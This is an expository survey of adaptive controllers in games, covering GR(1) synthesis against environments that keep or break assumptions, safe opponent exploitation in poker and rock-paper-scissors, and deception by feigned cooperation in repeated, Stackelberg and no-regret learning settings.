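When the environment stops keeping a promise, the controller switches strategy once that promise's score has roughly halved. If the score for heads is ½ and the score for tails is 1, then s is ½ for "tails only" and ½ − γ for "heads and tails", so "tails only" is already more likely. The halving times above are therefore about how long the controller keeps favouring a strategy that waits for a promise the environment no longer keeps.

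The main theorem is that, against a non-adversarial environment, the probability of drawing the right set tends to 1, except in a collection of plays with total probability 0. This is hard to prove without circular reasoning, because the controller's moves affect how often the environment visits each promised set, the visits determine the scores, and the scores determine the controller's moves.

Krishna and colleagues avoid this problem by showing that in any stretch of 2N steps, the controller follows a single library strategy for N steps in a row with at least a certain probability. This minimum probability falls over time, but slowly enough that such runs almost surely keep occurring. If N is at least as long as the environment's longest gap against any library strategy, each run includes a visit to every promised set that the environment keeps visiting. The scores of those promises therefore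 rise to 1, and the other scores fall to 0.

The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes, and the proof gives no useful estimate. With two assumptions, α₀ = 0.5 and N = 10, the lower bound on the probability of such a run is about 1 in 10⁴² around step 200.

A controller can also work without scores, for example by showing heads for one step, tails for two, heads for three, and so on. Eventually every phase is longer than the environment's longest gap, so the controller achieves every kind of match that the environment's promises allow. But the useful phases grow further apart, so the matches become rarer. Krishna and colleagues instead use the random mixture because it settles on the right strategy.

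### Tests on small games

Krishna and colleagues built a prototype called Grace and ran it on 12 benchmarks, each with two or three assumptions and two or three guarantees. The arenas had between 12 and 54 positions. As a baseline, they combined obliging games with a method for robust strategies that Roderick Bloem and others had published in 2010. The running times leave out the translation of the specification into an automaton. These are seven of the twelve results:

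| Benchmark | Grace (seconds) | Baseline (seconds) | Steps to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus arbiter, 2 clients | 3.9 | 1.8 | 72 |
| Matching pennies | 6.6 | 1.4 | 193 |
| Lift, 2 floors | 6.3 | 2.4 | 97 |
| Lift, 3 floors | 275 | 390 | 198 |
| Scheduler, 2 processes | 7.0 | 13.4 | 124 |
| Scheduler, 3 processes | 2,787 | over 3,600 | 274 |
| Dining philosophers, 3 | 635 | 992 | 218 |

Grace was faster than the baseline on 8 of the 12 benchmarks, and its advantage grew with the size of the benchmark. When the lift went from two floors to three, Grace's running time increased by a factor of 44 and the baseline's by a factor of 162. But the running times are long for such small games. Grace took 46 minutes on the three-process scheduler, which has only 40 positions.

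For the last column, Krishna and colleagues simulated each game 100 times. They counted the steps until the probability of the right set rose above 99% and stayed there. The averages range from 72 to 274 steps.

These counts don't follow from the published formulas. In matching pennies, the published γ alone keeps the probability of any set below 94% at step 193, where Krishna and colleagues report more than 99%. No set could reach 99% before about step 7 × 10²⁰. The prototype presumably uses a smaller γ or differs in some other way, so the counts are weak evidence about the algorithm as published.

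The simulated environments were also easy to learn. Each one behaved arbitrarily up to some point and then kept the same set of promises for the rest of the run, and none chose its promises in response to the controller. Few of them can have visited a promised set often before dropping the promise, because 60 such visits would have delayed convergence by hundreds of steps with the published monitor. The experiments therefore show that the controller can identify a settled environment, but they don't test it against one that builds trust by keeping a promise and then breaks it.

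### An environment that always shows the opposite side

Krishna and colleagues exclude the environment that always shows the opposite side. They don't work out how their controller would perform against it, though their definitions are enough to do so.

With probability 1, the controller never settles on heads or tails. If it settled on heads, the environment would show tails in every round, and the score for heads would sink to 0. The controller would then almost always draw the strategy for "tails only", which shows tails, so it can't have settled on heads. The same argument rules out settling on tails. The controller and the environment therefore both keep switching forever. Both assumptions hold, but no round produces a match and the specification fails, even though the controller has a winning strategy from every position.

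The waiting strategy doesn't get a match either, because it shows heads forever while the environment shows tails forever. But the environment has then broken its promise about heads, so the controller meets the specification. No strategy can guarantee a match, since the environment moves second and can always avoid one. Compared with waiting, the adaptive controller loses only the formal win, but that win is what synthesis is supposed to guarantee.

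The monitors are accurate here because the environment does show both sides again and again. Both scores therefore approach 1, and the controller draws the waiting strategy more and more often. But γ keeps the other strategies in the draw. At step 200 the controller still draws "tails only" about one time in twelve, and "heads only" equally often. These shares shrink roughly like 1/(2 ln t), which is too slow for the draws ever to stop. Whenever one of these draws makes the controller show the side it wasn't waiting on, the environment can show the side it has been withholding. The environment keeps both promises only because the controller keeps departing from the waiting strategy, yet the controller counts the result as evidence that the environment is reliable.

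This environment only has to see the controller's move before making its own. It doesn't need memory or a planned deception.

### What a wrong forecast can't destroy

Every strategy in the library stays inside W, and so does any mixture of them, however wrong the forecast is. The controller can therefore switch permanently to the strategy for the full set of assumptions at any time and meet the original specification. In matching pennies, it loses only because it never makes that switch. The robot in the knocking game loses in the same way if it never stops knocking.

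A designer can use this protection by setting a deadline after which the controller stops drawing and always plays the strategy for the full set. Anything that happens only finitely often doesn't affect whether a GR(1) specification is met, so the controller then meets the specification against every environment, including the one that always shows the opposite side. But the controller also stops adapting, so it waits forever for heads if the environment shows only tails after the deadline.

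Staying inside W protects the original yes-or-no specification but not the number of guarantees the controller delivers when a promise fails. One of the paper's examples can be recast as a robot in a lobby that must choose between two wings of a building and can't come back. Each wing has two rooms, and the occupant makes two promises. If the occupant keeps both, the robot can clean both rooms in either wing. If the occupant keeps only the first, the robot can still clean one room in the east wing but none in the west wing. Both wings lie inside W, so the library's strategy for the full set of promises may choose either one.

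An occupant can exploit this by keeping both promises until the robot has entered the west wing and then dropping the second. The robot cleans nothing, although it could have cleaned one room in the east wing. This occupant can still meet both conditions for a non-adversarial environment, because the set of promises it keeps forever is the same whatever the robot does. The theorem also remains true, because it covers only the controller's performance in the part of the arena where the play finally settles. Krishna and colleagues deliberately excuse irreversible mistakes made before that point. The robot could have avoided this one without losing anything, since the east wing is just as good when the occupant keeps both promises. But requiring the controller to avoid every such mistake brings back the computationally demanding problem that the library was designed to avoid.

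## Exploiting an opponent without becoming exploitable

Krishna and colleagues' controller only has to forecast which promises the environment will keep. In games where players move at the same time or hide information, a controller usually needs a more detailed forecast to exploit a weak opponent. The opponent's mistakes in these games are habits, such as playing rock too often, that no single move reveals. Most research on this problem comes from poker, where a program that deviates from its safe strategy can win more from weak players but may lose more to strong ones.

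### Mistakes that safe play doesn't punish

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates the choice with tic-tac-toe, which ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Suppose a player knows that a particular opponent tends to answer an opening in the middle correctly and draw, but to answer an opening in a corner with a mistake and lose. The corner opening is just as safe, so the player can exploit the mistake without taking any risk, as a strongly adaptive controller does.

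Now suppose the opponent opens in the middle. The safe reply is a corner, which leads to a draw. To win, the player has to reply on an edge, which would lose against correct play, and rely on this opponent's known tendency to go wrong after it. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the forecast of that mistake is right with probability p, the edge is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. That is better than a draw only if p is above one half, whereas the corner opening is better than a draw for any p above zero.

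In games with hidden information, a player can choose a strategy between these two extremes by mixing its moves at random in any proportion. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy plays each move with probability 1/3 and breaks even on average against any opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. Always playing paper then wins 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round on average, but it loses every round if the opponent switches to scissors.

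Exploitability measures this danger. If u(σ, τ) is the expected payoff of strategy σ against the opponent's strategy τ, and v is the value of the game, then

expl(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ)

The safe mixture has an exploitability of 0, and always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. A best response, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent, is often as exploitable as always playing paper.

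An opponent can take advantage of this by teaching the controller a false pattern. While the controller plays the safe mixture and watches, every move breaks even in expectation, so the opponent can favor rock for a hundred rounds without lowering its expected score. Once the controller starts playing paper, the opponent switches to scissors. Exploiting habits can still work well in practice. *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, an essay by a hobby programmer, reports that the programmer's own programs won 60–65% of their matches against other people's, and that the top programs won closer to 80%. The safe mixture would only have broken even in expectation.

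### Gifts and the budget they provide

In *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sandholm modeled an opponent by combining equilibrium play with the opponent's observed habits, and their program played a best response to that model. This put no limit on the program's losses. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured at the time that no program could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game. They later disproved the conjecture in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015) with several algorithms.

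Their solution depends on gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if the controller has an equilibrium strategy to which it is not a best response. In other words, the controller could play safely and still secure a gain above the value of the game. Safe exploitation is possible only if the opponent gives gifts. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the safe mixture is the only equilibrium strategy and every move does equally well against it. However predictable the opponent is in that game, the controller can profit only by taking a risk.

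Ganzfried and Sandholm therefore consider a version in which the opponent has an additional bad move. Suppose each round is played for 3 chips, and this move, a blank, costs the opponent 1 chip whatever the controller does. The value of the game is still 0, so a blank is a gift.

The controller keeps a budget k, which starts at 0. In each round it may use any strategy σ with an exploitability of at most k, and it picks the one that does best against its model of the opponent. It then sees the opponent's move a and updates the budget:

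new k = k + u(σ, a) − v

Suppose the controller's model predicts rock. Five rounds might go like this:

| Round | Budget | Controller's strategy | Opponent's move | Expected result | New budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Each move 1/3 | Rock | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | Each move 1/3 | Blank | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | Rock | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | Always paper | Scissors | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | Each move 1/3 | Scissors | 0 | 0 |

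In round 3, the controller's strategy wins 2 chips on average against rock and loses 1 against paper or scissors, so the gift from round 2 covers the risk. In round 4, the budget covers a full bet on rock, and the controller loses the bet.

The budget can't fall below 0, because the controller never risks more than it contains. The budget also equals the controller's total expected winnings above the value of the game, so that total never falls below the value, however wrong the model is and however the opponent plays. In the example, the opponent led the controller to expect rock, then won back everything it had lost, but no more. The controller would have kept the chip from round 2 if it had played the safe mixture throughout, but it bet that chip on a forecast and lost it.

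A variant of the rule plays safely until the budget covers a full best response, which would take three blanks in the example. Jeary and Turrini also describe an older rule that adds a small allowance to the budget every round, even if the opponent gives nothing. An allowance of 1/t chips in round t adds up to about 7.5 chips over 1,000 rounds. The controller can then experiment even in plain rock-paper-scissors, and its average loss per round tends to 0, but it may finish any finite match below the value of the game.

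### Restricted Nash responses

In a large game, the controller also needs a way to find the strategy that makes the best use of a given budget. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) finds it by solving a modified game. The opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise play anything, and the controller doesn't know which case applies. The controller's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

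For rock-paper-scissors at 3 chips a round, with a model that always plays rock, the calculation gives three answers:

| p | Restricted Nash response | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 2 | 1 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 3 | 3 |

The first 2 chips of gain add 1 chip of exploitability, and the third adds 2 more. Tossing a coin between the safe mixture and always playing paper is less efficient because it adds 1 chip of exploitability for every chip of gain.

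Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any strategy with the same or lower exploitability. A strategy that earned more would also do better in the modified game. They plotted gain against exploitability for two poker programs. The curves rose steeply and then flattened, so giving up a little gain removed most of the exploitability. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, found the same shape in a small poker game. Against one opponent, a response with p = 0.5 captured 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability.

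To test the method in a large game, Johanson and colleagues used two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They typically recorded 5 million hands to build a model of a program, then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response in a simplified version of the game. For the restricted responses they chose p to give an exploitability of about 100 millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 per hand. These are the results for four of the seven programs, with averages taken over all seven and a near-equilibrium program:

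| Program modeled | Near-equilibrium program against it | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |

The best responses earned the most from the programs they were computed for and lost to most of the others. Even A60, a very weak program, beat every best response except the one computed for it.

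Each restricted response's average includes the one opponent it was designed for. This makes the restricted responses look about as good as the near-equilibrium program, which averaged 56 millibets. Against the seven other programs, the restricted response to A60 averaged about 7 millibets and the near-equilibrium program averaged 51, while the best response to A60 lost 472. A restricted response thus avoids most of the losses from a wrong model, but safe play would still have been better.

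The restricted responses also carried over better to similar opponents. S1239 and S1399 are two near-equilibrium programs that differ only in how long their developers ran the same algorithm. The best response to S1399 won 75 millibets from S1239, while the best response to S1239 itself won 106. The restricted response to S1399 won 105 from S1239, while the restricted response to S1239 won 111.

Johanson and colleagues then let a learning algorithm choose among four such counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands. When all four were restricted responses, the learner won more than the near-equilibrium program did, even against two competition programs it had no models of. With best responses, it did badly against those two.

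### Why leading poker programs played it safe

Libratus defeated top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em without depending on this kind of adaptation. Jeary and Turrini say such programs are designed to play as close to an equilibrium as possible, which avoids losing in the long run against any opponent. A program can beat a professional without modelling them if the professional makes enough mistakes that lose against safe play. Johanson and colleagues' near-equilibrium program also beat all seven of its opponents without adapting.

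A restricted response limits the damage from a bad model, but a program that has to learn its model during play also needs more evidence than a match usually provides. Li and Huang estimate that it takes about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of the equilibrium's 10%. In their small poker game, 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each kind of situation. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) still describes the effectiveness of opponent modeling in games with hidden information as "quite limited".

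### Checking the strategy instead of the model

Li and Huang accept that the model will often be wrong and check the resulting strategy instead:

1. The program counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation. It treats a difference from equilibrium play as a habit only when a confidence interval puts it clearly outside the normal range.
2. It builds a model from the smallest differences consistent with the data.
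3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of p.
4. It calculates the exact exploitability of each response by working through the whole game tree, and rejects any that exceeds a fixed limit.

The main tests used Leduc hold'em, a miniature poker game, with exploitability limited to 0.15 chips per hand. Over 800 hands against each of 24 flawed opponents, the program's gain settled at an average of 0.209 chips per hand. A rival method that played a full best response only after finding proof that a habit was profitable to exploit gained 0.034, and it often never found that proof. Another rival, which chose between equilibrium play and a best response by coin toss, gained slightly more than the program, 0.227, but one of its strategies had an exploitability of 2.04, almost 14 times the limit. A player who knew each opponent's exact strategy could have gained 1.169,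 so the safe program achieved about 18% of the possible gain.

In one test, the opponent set a trap by playing with strong habits until the program began to exploit them, then switching to a best response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand over the whole match. Without the limit, it would have lost 1.25 per hand, and more than 3 on the worst hands. The program's cautious models also helped protect it, keeping its exploitability below 0.07 in all the tests with adaptive opponents.

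Li and Huang audited 36,000 hands in three games, and none broke the guarantee. This mostly confirms that the program works as designed, because the guarantee follows from the calculation in step 4. How much the program can gain is less certain. Of the 12 opponents whose mistakes were spread thinly over many decisions, it exploited 1 within 800 hands, 5 within 2,400 and 7 within 5,000. In a slightly larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing in 800 hands from three opponents who made a few gross blunders, although a best response would have won at least 1.3 chips per hand from each. The blunders occurred in situations too rare for the program to confirm them.

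The exact check takes 3 milliseconds in Leduc, which has 288 distinct decision points. Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹, so nobody can check a strategy this way. Programs for large games look only a few moves ahead and estimate what happens after that. Milec and colleagues point out that earlier programs of this kind assumed perfect play beyond those moves, so they couldn't plan for the opponent's later mistakes.

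Their method instead estimates the later part of the game from the model of the opponent. They tested it in a two-by-two game of Battleships against an opponent who always shot at the top left corner last. The earlier method had to look three of the opponent's moves ahead before it hid its ship there. The new method needed to look only one move ahead, which raised its win rate from 25% to 100%. It also found the right hiding place in a five-by-five game with more than 10⁵⁰ possible histories. Against four predictable opponents in Leduc, it won between 2.3 and 5 chips per hand, compared with between 1 and 5 for the earlier method. But against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, its advantage shrank to 2.54 against 2.48. In these tests, the method received the opponent's strategy in advance. In Leduc, it also couldn't recover a completely safe strategy even when set to ignore the model, because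 it considered only two ways of playing the later part of the game.

*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a program may depart from a fixed reference strategy over a whole session. It measures the departure by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Each departure uses up part of an allowance that nothing refills, not even gifts from the opponent. Before each decision, the program estimates the immediate risk of departing and what it could gain by using the same allowance later. If the opponent's recent behavior differs too much from its earlier behavior, the program returns to the reference strategy.

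In Leduc, this raised the average result against weak opponents by 0.0718 and lowered the result against the worst opponent by 0.0126. The program also captured 78% of the valuable late-session opportunities, compared with 63% for a version that ignored future ones. In simplified no-limit hold'em, it gained 42.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. These results are promising for larger games, but the allowance limits how differently the program plays, not how many chips it can lose, so the loss figure depends on which opponents the researchers tested.

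The choice of test opponents also matters in *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), which trained a neural network to read the record of earlier hands and exploit weak play. The network exploited even kinds of opponents it hadn't met in training, and it performed no worse against equilibrium opponents. But a risky strategy doesn't necessarily lose to an equilibrium opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against the safe mixture, although it is as exploitable as a strategy can be. Only an opponent that looks for weaknesses, as Li and Huang's did, can show whether such a program is safe.

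### Where the budget rule falls short

Ganzfried and Sandholm's rule requires the exact value of the game and at least one exact equilibrium strategy, neither of which is available for large poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the value with the worst result that the program's original strategy could get. Adapting then never lowers the program's expected total below what that strategy already guaranteed. However, the budget can now grow even when the opponent has given nothing away. Suppose the original strategy could lose 5 chips per round to a perfect opponent, and the actual opponent only breaks even against it. The budget can then grow by 5 chips per round, and a deceptive opponent can later win those chips.

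*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) proposes a similar standard, called adaptation safety, which requires only that adapting doesn't make a strategy more exploitable. This is easier to meet in games where even the best available strategy has weaknesses, but it doesn't protect against those weaknesses.

The controller also has to measure what it has won in expectation, because actual winnings include luck. A controller that plays the safe mixture for 100 rounds at 3 chips each will be at least 20 chips ahead or behind about 40% of the time, even if the opponent gives no gifts. If it treated lucky winnings as a budget, it would risk them when it was ahead without recovering its losses when it was behind. Against an opponent ready to punish it, its expected total would fall below the value of the game. Luck obscures expected winnings even more in poker,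 where Johanson and colleagues calculate that a player who is 10 millibets per hand stronger needs more than a million hands to be 95% sure of finishing ahead.

In rock-paper-scissors, the controller can calculate the expected result because it sees the opponent's move, but in poker the result also depends on the opponent's cards. Jeary and Turrini's algorithm assumes that the players reveal their cards after each hand, and that the opponent would have played perfectly in every situation the hand didn't reach. This underestimates the gifts but keeps the guarantee. But a player who folds normally doesn't show any cards. An opponent who folds the best possible hand gives away a great deal, but the controller can't tell this from a sensible fold and has to leave it out of the budget. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) measures how much of this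 hidden behavior a player can uncover without falling below a guaranteed minimum.

Even with perfect measurement, the budget rule prevents an expected loss only over the match as a whole, so an opponent who has given many gifts can win them all back in a single round. Li and Huang's limit applies to each hand instead, so no single hand can have a large expected loss. But small losses can add up, and 800 hands at the limit of 0.15 chips would give an expected loss of 120 chips.

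Protecting the total makes sense for chips, because a chip won on Monday makes up for one lost on Friday, but it makes less sense for a robot that could be damaged or stranded. Suppose the robot plays the corridor game once a day, and a clear floor cuts its cost from the guaranteed 10 to 3, a gift of 7. If getting stuck in the lobby has an infinite cost, no number of gifts can cover the risk, so the robot never goes there. If the designer instead sets that cost at 100, the robot risks 90 more than its guaranteed cost. After 13 days with a clear floor, it has a budget of 91 and may enter the lobby. The occupant can then strand it, yet the fortnight still counts as a success under the rule, because the total cost of 139 is below the guaranteed 140.

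## When pretending to cooperate pays

An occupant who wants to strand the robot in the lobby must first let it make thirteen easy trips down the corridor. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the occupant gains from the betrayal and what they lose by cooperating until then. We can calculate both by analyzing the problem from the occupant's side.

### Trust built up to be cashed in

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, for example an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. The adviser can show reliability only through actions, such as repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy has a reason to behave like a friend. While little is at stake, an enemy loses little by advising honestly and preserves the credibility that a later lie will need. The enemy should betray the agent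 once a single lie is worth more than staying credible, and Sobel describes when this happens.

A two-round example shows how this works. In each round, the robot can rely on the occupant or play safe. Playing safe yields 0. If the robot relies on the occupant in round one, it gains 1 if the occupant cooperates and loses 1 otherwise. In round two, it gains 10 or loses L. The robot initially believes with probability 0.8 that the occupant is friendly, and a friendly occupant always cooperates. A hostile occupant gains 1 by betraying the robot in round one or 10 by betraying it in round two.

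If hostile occupants betray the robot in round one, they get 1 and nothing more, because the robot won't rely on them again. If they wait, they can get 10, so they cooperate in round one as long as they expect the robot to rely on them in round two. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief after a good first round:

0.8 × 1 / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

The good record doesn't help the robot tell which kind of occupant it faces, because both kinds would have produced it. Krishna and colleagues' monitor doesn't account for this, and its patience grows with every visit. Relying on the occupant in round two has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L for the robot, so it is unwise if L is above 40.

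When L is above 40, neither player can settle on a fixed plan. If the robot always played safe in round two, hostile occupants would gain nothing by waiting and would betray it at once. But then only friendly occupants would cooperate in round one, so the robot should rely on anyone who did, and waiting would again benefit hostile occupants. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize. With L = 100, a hostile occupant cooperates in round one with probability 0.4. After a good first round, the robot's belief that the occupant is friendly rises to 0.91, where relying on the occupant just breaks even. The robot then does so with probability 0.1, which makes waiting and immediate betrayal equally good for a hostile occupant.

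Now suppose that good behavior in round one also costs hostile occupants an amount c. Pretending then brings them 10 − c if the robot relies on them in round two, so it beats immediate betrayal only if c is below 9. If c is higher for some hostile occupants than for others, only some of them will pretend, and a good first round becomes informative:

| Hostile occupants who cooperate in round one | Robot's belief afterwards | Reliance pays if L is below |
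|---|---|---|
| All | 0.80 | 40 |
| Half | 0.89 | 80 |
| One in ten | 0.98 | 400 |
| None | 1 | any amount |

A designer who wants to test an environment should therefore ask for favors that a friend could easily grant but that would set back an enemy. The robot learns more from one favor that most enemies would refuse than from a hundred that an enemy could grant without hurting its own goals.

The designer can also keep the occupant from choosing when to betray the robot. Suppose L is 10 and the two rounds come in a random order that the occupant can't detect. Betrayal then brings 5.5 on average in either round, so hostile occupants betray the robot at once if behaving well is even slightly burdensome. The robot sometimes loses 10 in the first round, but it never faces a hostile occupant twice, and its expected total rises from 7 to 7.7.

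### Long games with equal stakes

In the two-round example, the last round matters ten times as much as the first. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies pretense when all rounds have the same stakes. In every round, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets *a*, which is more than 1, and the other gets *b*, which is less than 0.

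If both players know the number of rounds and know each other to be rational, they defect in every round. Defecting is better in the last round, whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But people in experiments often cooperate for many rounds.

Kreps and colleagues explain this by giving the controller a small doubt about whether the environment is selfish. Suppose the controller thinks there is a probability δ that the environment can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the controller's previous move. In fact, the environment is rational and selfish. If it defects without provocation, it reveals this, and both players get 0 in every later round, so it gains at most *a* by defecting.

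If the game is long enough, the environment gains more by pretending to cooperate than by defecting. With n rounds left, the controller can secure an expected payoff of at least δn + b by cooperating until the environment first defects. An environment that plays tit-for-tat always finishes within a − b of the controller's total, so its expected payoff also grows with n. Kreps and colleagues prove that the environment imitates tit-for-tat with certainty while more than (2a − 4b + 2δ)/δ rounds remain.

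With a = 1.5, b = −1 and δ = 0.1, this comes to 72 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the environment pretends to cooperate for at least the first 928, and the controller's belief stays at 0.1 throughout. The number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. The proven limits are loose. If the environment were certain to play tit-for-tat, they would still allow defection in the last ten rounds, although the controller should defect only in the last one.

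The controller may even know that the environment is only pretending to cooperate. If the environment isn't sure that the controller knows, the controller does better by acting as if it were deceived, and cooperation continues until near the end.

Whether doubt leads to cooperation depends on the kind of doubt, however. If one player suspects only that the other enjoys mutual cooperation, and both know that the first player does not, both defect throughout. If each player has this suspicion about the other, an equilibrium with long cooperation exists, but so do equilibria without it. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the original model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behavior well.

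### Imitating another kind of opponent

A deceiver can also benefit from imitating a different enemy rather than a friend. The standard setting is a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, in which the controller commits to a strategy, which may be random, and the environment observes it and responds. The best commitment depends on the environment's payoffs. If the controller doesn't know them, it can try different commitments and infer the payoffs from the responses, but the environment can respond as if it had other payoffs.

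*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two sites. The controller loses 1 if an attack succeeds and nothing if it fails. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on site A and 1 from a successful attack on site B. The controller should guard A three quarters of the time and B one quarter, so that the attacker's expected gain is 3/4 at either site. By the usual convention, the attacker breaks ties in the controller's favor and attacks A, so the controller loses 1/4 on average.

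Suppose instead that the attacker responds as if A were worth only 1. The controller infers that the sites are equally attractive and splits the guard's time evenly between them. The attacker still attacks A but now gets 3/2, and the controller's loss doubles to 1/2.

The equal split also secures the controller's enforceable value. Gan and colleagues prove that in security games of this kind, an attacker can always get its best possible outcome by leading the controller to such a strategy. The controller could have computed the equal split without learning anything about the attacker.

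*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to all finite leader-follower games. The environment picks the outcome it wants and pretends that it would respond to more tempting commitments by hurting the controller. The controller then accepts that outcome, provided it yields at least the enforceable value. Birmpas and colleagues prove that the environment can bring about exactly these outcomes and can compute suitable fake payoffs in polynomial time.

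This kind of deception can therefore wipe out everything the controller hoped to gain by learning, but it can't push the controller below its enforceable value as long as the environment keeps pretending. Gan and colleagues leave out attackers who stop pretending, because the controller would notice, but one round may be enough to push the controller below that value. An attacker who really prefers B could teach the controller to guard A three quarters of the time and then attack B. The controller would lose 3/4 on average in that round, whereas guarding A and B equally often would have limited the loss to 1/2.

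One remedy is for the controller to announce in advance how it will use what it learns. Suppose it announces that if the sites seem equally attractive, it will guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker with the pretended payoffs would then attack B. To maintain the pretense, the real attacker must also attack B and gets only 0.51, less than the 3/4 it would get by responding honestly. For security games, Gan and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds the best such policy, by a measure suited to those games.

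In other games, finding the best policy is much harder. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proves that even a good approximation is NP-hard to compute when the environment may be one of many types, though the problem is tractable for a small, fixed number of types. In the paper's example, a ranger faces one of two types of poacher, and one type gains by imitating the other. The best policy removes this incentive and raises the ranger's result against the would-be imitator from 0 to 1/2. Against the other, honest type, it lowers the result only slightly, from 0 to −0.005.

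Another remedy is to learn more slowly. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, consider an environment that multiplies the value of future payoffs by γ for each round of waiting. Misleading the controller costs the environment something now and pays off only when the controller acts on the false lesson. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the controller waits D rounds before using an observation, the later gain is worth at most

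γᴰ / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, this limit is 10 without a delay and about 0.05 with a delay of 50 rounds. With the delay, the environment will never give up more than this amount in a round to mislead the controller, so the learning algorithm only has to tolerate slightly wrong responses. However, the delay also slows learning. The method also requires an environment that values the future less than the present, so a patient environment can still gain by lying.

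### Steering a learner that has no regrets

Many learning algorithms favor actions that have done well so far, without trying to infer the environment's payoffs. Such an algorithm is "no-regret" if any shortfall between its average payoff and that of the best single action in hindsight shrinks to zero over time. Unlike the regret that Hunter and colleagues minimize, this comparison keeps the environment's moves fixed, even if other actions would have changed them.

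*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) examines how much an environment can gain against a controller that is a no-regret learner. It compares this gain with the Stackelberg value, which here is the most the environment could get by committing to one strategy, possibly random, if the controller responded optimally. The environment can get about this much per round against any no-regret learner by playing essentially the same strategy throughout.

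It can get more from a mean-based learner, which almost always plays one of the actions with the highest running totals. Several widely used algorithms work this way, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability toward actions in proportion to their past success. In a version of the example by Deng and colleagues, the first number in each cell is the environment's payoff and the second is the controller's:

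| Environment's move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The environment would benefit from playing Bottom while the controller plays Right. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the controller responds with Middle and the environment gets −2. No other commitment gives it more than 0, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

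Suppose instead that the environment plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500. The controller keeps a total of what each action would have earned:

| After round | Left | Middle | Right | Controller's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 505 | 0 | −495 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −495 | 0 | 0 | none |

Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total takes the whole second half to recover from the first half. Meanwhile, the controller plays Right for about 495 rounds. The environment gets 2 in each of those rounds, an average of almost 1 per round over the whole game.

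The controller ends with a total of 0. It could have earned almost 500 by switching to Middle, yet its regret is 0 because no single action would have done better over all 1,000 rounds. It also got no less than it could have guaranteed by always playing Right. In the long run, every no-regret learner averages at least what it could have guaranteed, because the best single action in hindsight always earns at least that much. As in leader-follower games, the deceiver can deprive the controller of possible gains but can't push it below its guarantee.

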